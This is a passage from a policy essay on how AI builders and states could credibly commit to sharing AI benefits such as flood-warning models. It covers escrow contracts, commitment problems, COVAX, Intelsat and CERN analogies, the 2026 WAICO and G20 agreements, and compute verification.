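These arrangements raise d, the chance that someone notices a breach, where it was lowest. An evaluator inside the company may see a dangerous model or a careless test months before the public could. The evaluators cannot fine the company or stop a release, so the effect depends on who reads their reports. The trust and OpenAI's safety committee are obvious candidates, because they can act and would otherwise depend largely on what managers tell them.

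The US government has promised a wider system of audits. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to apply. The companies will also choose the auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client. Publishing the audit reports would reduce that risk.

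These inspections all concern safety and internal controls. An auditor could confirm that a company secures its models, tests them honestly and follows its own procedures without checking which countries it had refused access. A company could therefore pass every audit while giving its best forecasts only to its home government's allies.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. American regulators also assess how banks benefit the public. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, they examine whether banks serve poorer neighbourhoods in the areas where they do business, and they publish the ratings. Similar examinations of AI companies could cover the delivery and repair records that outsiders now lack. Evaluators with an employee's access could probably collect many of these records in a few weeks if the company agreed to widen their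 task.

### A promise narrow enough to enforce

Companies can most easily bind themselves to small, precise promises. A company that promised 40 coastal weather offices a warning model for ten years could pay for the service in advance through an independent fund and deposit a copy of the model with an escrow agent, who would release it if the service stopped. The contract could name the offices, let each bring a claim before an arbitrator and set a penalty of $50 million.

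An office would notice at once if its warnings stopped, so d is close to 1. If e is 0.8, the company expects to lose $40 million by withdrawing, which is enough to deter it if withdrawing would save $20 million. The same sum would be trivial compared with the trillions at stake in a Windfall Clause, and nobody could be as certain that a company had stopped benefiting humanity.

The company's own government could still break the arrangement. An escrow agent in the United States would have to obey an export order like the one of June 2026, just as the company would. The offices would be safer if the agent held the copy in another country from the day of signing. This is much easier to arrange for a rainfall model than for one that can break into computers.

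## Whether states can bind themselves

A warning model stored in a second country protects a weather office only as long as that country's government keeps its promises. A company that breaks a contract can be sued, but no court can make the United States or China hand over a model or keep a server running. A government that wants to break a promise can also often change its laws first.

### Why a rising power's promises are weak

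In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that no higher authority enforces bargains between states, so a state that expects to grow stronger has trouble convincing its rival that it won't reopen a bargain later. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargains fail this way when power shifts quickly and the shift is larger than what the two sides would lose by fighting.

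The argument also applies to contests short of war, such as sabotaging data centres or cutting off minerals for chips. For example, suppose a leader and a follower divide gains from AI worth 100 a year for three years. In any year, the follower can start a contest that costs each side 10 and fixes the division from that year on. If a contest in the first year would win the follower half the gains, it is worth 3 × 50 - 10 = 140 to the follower. The leader has to offer the follower at least 140 over the three years to prevent it.

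| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change: follower's share if it contests | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Least the leader must pay | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Fast change: follower's share if it contests | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Least the leader must pay | 130 | 10 | 0 |

When change is slow, the leader can make the payments and the bargain holds, but when change is fast, the leader would have to pay 130 in a year that yields only 100. Both sides would prefer an equal split in all three years, which would give each 150, to a contest. But from the second year the follower could gain only 10 by contesting, so the leader would have no reason to keep paying it 50 a year. Because the follower foresees this, it contests at once.

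AI could produce rapid change. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that the prospect of AI building better AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Developers keep some of their strongest models private. A follower that cannot tell how quickly the leader is advancing may assume the worst and act on it.

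Most countries that need flood warnings cannot threaten the leader, so their problem differs from that of a rival, which may get a bad bargain or a fight. In the example, a follower with nothing to gain from a contest receives nothing in any year. A small island state in that position depends on the leader's continued goodwill.

Weather services have kept a promise to share observations for decades, though no court enforces it. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather data through much of the Cold War, and since 2021 the UN weather agency, WMO, has had a policy that members "shall" exchange core data freely. Each country needs the others' readings every few hours and would quickly notice if they stopped. Finished AI models mostly go in one direction, from developer to recipient, so a recipient has much less to withhold in return.

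### Sharing resources, access or money

Claire Dennis and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They distinguish between sharing resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money made from AI. How much a recipient keeps after a dispute with the provider depends on the details of the arrangement.

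| What the builder's state shares | What the recipient keeps if sharing stops | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data, training methods or skilled staff | Installed chips, copied data and people who have learned the work | The recipient builds something dangerous or passes the chips to a rival |
| Access to a hosted model | Only the answers it has already received | The builder's state uses the threat of withdrawal as pressure |
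| Open weights | A working copy | Nobody can recall a harmful model |
| Profits, tax revenue or shares in AI companies | Money already paid, and any shares it owns outright | Payments depend on budgets and politics, and money may not buy the missing technology |

Access can serve as a reward for following safety standards only if the builder can withdraw it, but that leaves the recipient with little security. GovAI warns that powerful states could also use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. As a partial remedy, a state could give away storm-warning models permanently and attach conditions only to models that could help someone attack a power grid. An independent panel rather than the builder's foreign ministry could then decide whether a recipient had broken the conditions.

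Market forces may make some of this unnecessary, since people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. But those services can disappear as quickly as Fable 5 did in June 2026. GovAI recommends starting with low-risk measures, including basic digital infrastructure and applications that serve the UN's development goals, while governments negotiate over the rest. Weather warnings are a good example of such an application.

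Governments have backed away from stronger obligations before. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention would have made deep-sea mining companies share technology with an international enterprise. The United States and other industrial countries objected, and a 1994 agreement dropped the requirement.

### Equal access during the pandemic

COVAX had to keep a promise of fair access to vaccines while its members were competing for scarce doses. About 190 economies joined. The scheme planned to offer every participant enough doses for 20 per cent of its people before giving any participant more, and to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

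COVAX members remained free to buy their own vaccines. *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access* (So and Woo, 2020) reports advance purchases of 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a vaccine. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's population, had reserved 51 per cent of these doses. COVAX raised money more slowly and was behind them in the queue for vaccines.

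COVAX, the global program for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. COVAX had planned to ship two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not ship its billionth until mid-January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

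COVAX still did a lot of good, delivering almost 2 billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023. India's decision to put its own citizens first is also easy to defend, because they were dying in large numbers. The weakness was in the design. COVAX asked rich members to support equal access without giving up their right to buy first, and it let one government interrupt much of the supply.

Whether AI resembles vaccines in this respect depends on the system. China can give Nepal a copy of a rainfall model and keep its own, so a builder could not cite a shortage as a reason to refuse. A large hosted model is more like a vaccine, because the chips that answer a foreign ministry's questions cannot do other work at the same time. A state that promised access to such a model would need to reserve computing capacity in advance, ideally in more than one country.

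### Control rights

A state can stop giving a gift, but a control right is harder to take back because its holder can use it to block attempts to remove it. Power sharing gives other countries such rights, or capabilities of their own that limit what the builder can do. For example, they might vote on who may use a model, or each hold part of a cryptographic key, so that a new version runs only if three of five governments agree.

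Britain and the United States shared control of 60 American Thor nuclear missiles that Britain hosted between 1959 and 1963. A launch required a British and an American officer to turn separate keys. This gave Britain a veto over those missiles but not over the rest of the American arsenal. Similarly, sharing a key to one AI model would leave its builder free to train another.

If a model runs in a data centre on the builder's soil, the builder's government can also send in officials and ignore the vote. Partners are safer if some of the computers and a usable copy of the weights are in their territory, but this arrangement worries builders most because each additional site gives spies another chance to steal the model.

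Governments have other reasons to resist binding themselves. The US government could hardly have blocked Fable 5 so quickly if it had needed the consent of four allies, and a government that believes a model could endanger its citizens will want to be able to act that quickly. The Pentagon would not accept even an American supplier's influence over the systems it uses, so it is unlikely to welcome a foreign government's.

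Yet a leader can gain by limiting its own freedom to act. In the fast-change example above, the leader gets 140 after a contest and 150 from an equal split, if the follower believes the promise to split. Sharing control would therefore gain the leader 10 if it made that promise believable. These figures are invented, and a leader that expects to win any contest with little loss would see no such gain, so the best time to negotiate is while the outcome is still uncertain.

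### Intelsat as a model

States could also build advanced AI together. Most proposals have used the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, prefer Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They expect its main uses to be commercial, like those of satellites, rather than military or scientific.

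When a group of mostly Western countries set up Intelsat in 1964, the American company Comsat held 61 per cent of the investment and the same share of the votes. Important decisions required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote, or 73.5 per cent in all. The other members together had 39 per cent, so they could not make these decisions without the United States, which in turn needed about a third of their votes.

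Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board. The United States had dominated the organisation, but its share fell as other countries' traffic grew. By the end of the century it was less than a quarter, and the organisation had more than 140 members.

The United States had a reason to accept it that may not apply to AI. An international telephone call needs a ground station at both ends, so American satellites were of little use without foreign partners. An American company can train a model and sell it at home without any foreign government's help. The closest equivalent to the foreign ground stations is the supply of chips, which depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Countries that provide these could ask for votes in return for continued supply, but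 most flood-prone countries could not.

Intelsat's public structure did not last either. Private competitors complained about its privileges, and in 2000 the US Congress passed a law that restricted its access to the American market unless it became a commercial company. It privatised in 2001, and private equity firms bought it in 2005. A small intergovernmental body remained to supervise its commitments to poorer and remote countries. An AI project could also be privatised and sold once its shares were valuable enough, so its founding treaty would need to specify which services continue after a sale and who pays for them.

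### CERN, an allied project and the view from outside

CERN gives each member state one vote in its council, although Germany pays far more than Bulgaria. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European "CERN for AI" in January 2025 and estimated its cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

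Equal votes would protect small members much better than Intelsat's rules did, but a country that paid for most of the computers might not agree to them. CERN's openness is also difficult to copy, because some AI models could be used as weapons if published, unlike measurements of a particle. This risk mostly doesn't apply to weather models. The European forecasting centre, ECMWF, is already a joint project of more than 20 states and has an open AI model.

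MacAskill later turned the Intelsat idea into a specific design, with draft treaty text. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he writes that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and vote in proportion to their ownership, with the United States holding 52 per cent. Members would spread control of the computers and model weights among themselves and ban the most advanced training outside the project. MacAskill presents this as his best guess and says he is not confident in every part.

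With 52 per cent of the vote, the United States would win any decision that needed a simple majority. If a decision needed two-thirds, it would have to find partners with almost 15 per cent. Which decisions needed two-thirds would therefore matter more to allies than the size of their shares. An ally that cared about flood warnings would want a two-thirds vote to be required to cut off a member. Countries outside the project would still have no vote.

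Having many partners also makes secrets harder to keep. In the comments on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, an online post about the report, one reader thought that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. But a purely American company also has to worry about foreign staff, suppliers and hackers. Spreading encrypted parts of a model among members would be safer than giving each of them a complete copy, but would protect them less against the leader.

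Outsiders are the harder problem. To China, an alliance that tries to monopolise AGI looks much like the case in the table's fast-change row, and the alliance's assurances would be no more enforceable than any other rising power's. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist, but a monopoly on AGI rules out a second project, so the allies would have to persuade China to stop or force it to. Offering China profits or access would help only if it expected the allies to honour the offer after they succeeded. Admitting China as a member would make the promise more believable but would alarm everyone worried about theft.

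A looser design would leave development to companies and open their shares to investors around the world, under rules that governments agreed on. Foreign shareholders would gain from the leading company's success and so have less reason to obstruct it. They would still have little say over who could use a model, and the company's home government could block their countries' access even if they still received dividends.

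### The agreements of 2026

None of these joint AGI projects exists. What governments have actually agreed, or begun to negotiate, is much weaker.

| | What states have promised | Who could check | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | To cooperate on skills, technology, open-source projects and UN goals | Its council and secretariat, if members let them | Mainly trust and influence among members |
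| China's pledges when WAICO began | 5,000 training places, and its weather-warning system MAZU in 30 countries, over five years | Recipients, journalists and researchers | Reputation |
| G20 objectives | Voluntary steps such as sharing information about workers' skills | Each government reports on itself | Almost nothing |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | Independent experts, under Britain's proposal | Undecided |
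| US-China understandings | Human control of AI, and guardrails without published details | Neither side reliably | The other side might abandon the same restraint |

Twenty-nine countries founded WAICO in July 2026, and eight more had joined by the end of the month. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a report for China's state news agency.

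Any state may join WAICO. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The organisation will train people, support joint research, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and help the United Nations carry out its own plans. None of these tasks commits a member to supply a fixed amount of computing power or to keep a service running for foreign users during a dispute.

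*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compares the organization's proposed design with 14 other international arrangements for AI, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. In June, WAICO scored 1 out of 5, tied for last with two other declarations, while the Global Partnership on AI, which admits countries with shared democratic values, scored 4. WAICO had not yet defined who would pay or who would make decisions. The signed agreement has since added a charter, a secretariat and a list of members, so it would now score at least 3.

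The remaining two points would show whether WAICO can bind China. If China pays for most of the budget, the secretariat will find it difficult to criticise a late MAZU update. If decisions require consensus, China could block any finding against itself. Guey and colleagues also found that WAICO's founding statements put more weight on sovereignty and development than on rights and safety. That emphasis makes WAICO attractive to countries that resent Western conditions, but it will probably also make WAICO reluctant to inspect a member against its will.

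China's own pledges are easier to judge because they contain numbers. aicentral reports in *China Plants The Flag* that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training and research places over five years, along with MAZU for 30 countries. Spread over about 140 developing countries, that is roughly seven places per country per year. Outsiders will be able to count the places, and the people trained will keep their skills whatever China does next. It will be harder for outsiders to tell whether all 30 countries receive the same version of MAZU.

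Competition may protect recipient countries more than WAICO's rules do. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI. India joined Pax Silica in February. A country that can turn to either side is in a stronger position than one with a single supplier. This protection weakens if the country has to choose a side and cannot afford to replace its systems later.

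The wider G20 reached an agreement in September 2026 largely by avoiding obligations. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all members, including China and Russia, supported it. In its *AI Prosperity Objectives*, the G20 (2026) encouraged "the voluntary sharing of information" about training workers and adopting AI. States give up nothing by signing such agreements, though the agreements can build habits of cooperation.

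Britain hopes to go further when it leads the G20 in 2027. Burnham wants the leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at that November's summit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people can detect when AI goes wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents promptly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public is confident that AI is a force for good. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

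Independent checks would make the compact more credible than the G20's September agreement. But the aim most relevant to shared benefit is also the vaguest, since almost any government could say its AI was good for science and medicine. None of the four aims includes a guarantee that a country may keep using a system it relies on. Adding one for disaster-warning systems would be a modest change and would give countries without AI companies a reason to support the compact.

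Both leading AI powers would have to accept the result. AP quotes President Trump's view in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says few people know what form the compact will take and quotes an official who favours something like a coalition of the willing. Middle powers could agree on common tests and refuse to buy models that had not passed them. This would put commercial pressure on builders but would not stop Washington or Beijing from withdrawing a model.

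Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

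An unwritten understanding can still be useful. In September the two governments had already announced a channel for AI incidents, which might stop one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack. But officials who replace Bessent may remember the military agreement differently, and each side could claim to respect it while letting an officer approve hundreds of machine-chosen targets an hour. In 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments at least included it in their published accounts. Neither agreement covers what the two countries owe to anyone else.

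### What inspectors can count

States are more willing to restrain themselves if they can see that others are doing the same. Large AI training runs are fairly well suited to inspection, because they need thousands of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. The computing used in a run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run.

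*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at 40 per cent of that speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit, while 10,000 would need about three days. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large data centres and ignore small offices.

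*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check whether states are complying with such agreements. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A state that evaded one method might still be caught by another. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat it. Inspectors would also need to check what chips were doing without learning military or commercial secrets.

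Even a perfect count of chips would miss a lot. A fixed limit on computing becomes looser every year because better training methods produce stronger models from the same amount, and a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had tested a model without knowing whether the tests were good enough. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

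States can also lose the political will to allow inspections while the inspection methods still work. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. American officials could still count many Russian missiles by satellite, but they could not make Russia readmit the inspectors.

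Counting chips reveals almost nothing about what they are used for. A data centre looks the same from outside whether people use it to design drugs or plan an invasion, and they may do both on the same day. Most climate tools would escape attention. Google trained its GraphCast weather model on 32 chips in about four weeks, a tiny fraction of the computing that Scher's treaty would allow.

Checking that distribution is fair requires different evidence, much of which the recipients could collect themselves. Each weather office that runs a local copy could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes whenever the file changes. If Pakistan's fingerprint matched Sri Lanka's, they would know they had the same version. Offices that use a hosted service could record when each forecast arrived and send the times to WMO, which could publish the delays by country. This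 would cost very little, and the builder would not have to reveal how its model works.

Publishing the delays would embarrass a builder that favoured its friends but would not restore anyone's service. The obvious retaliation, withholding local weather readings from the builder, would break WMO rules and worsen forecasts for the region that had already lost its warnings.
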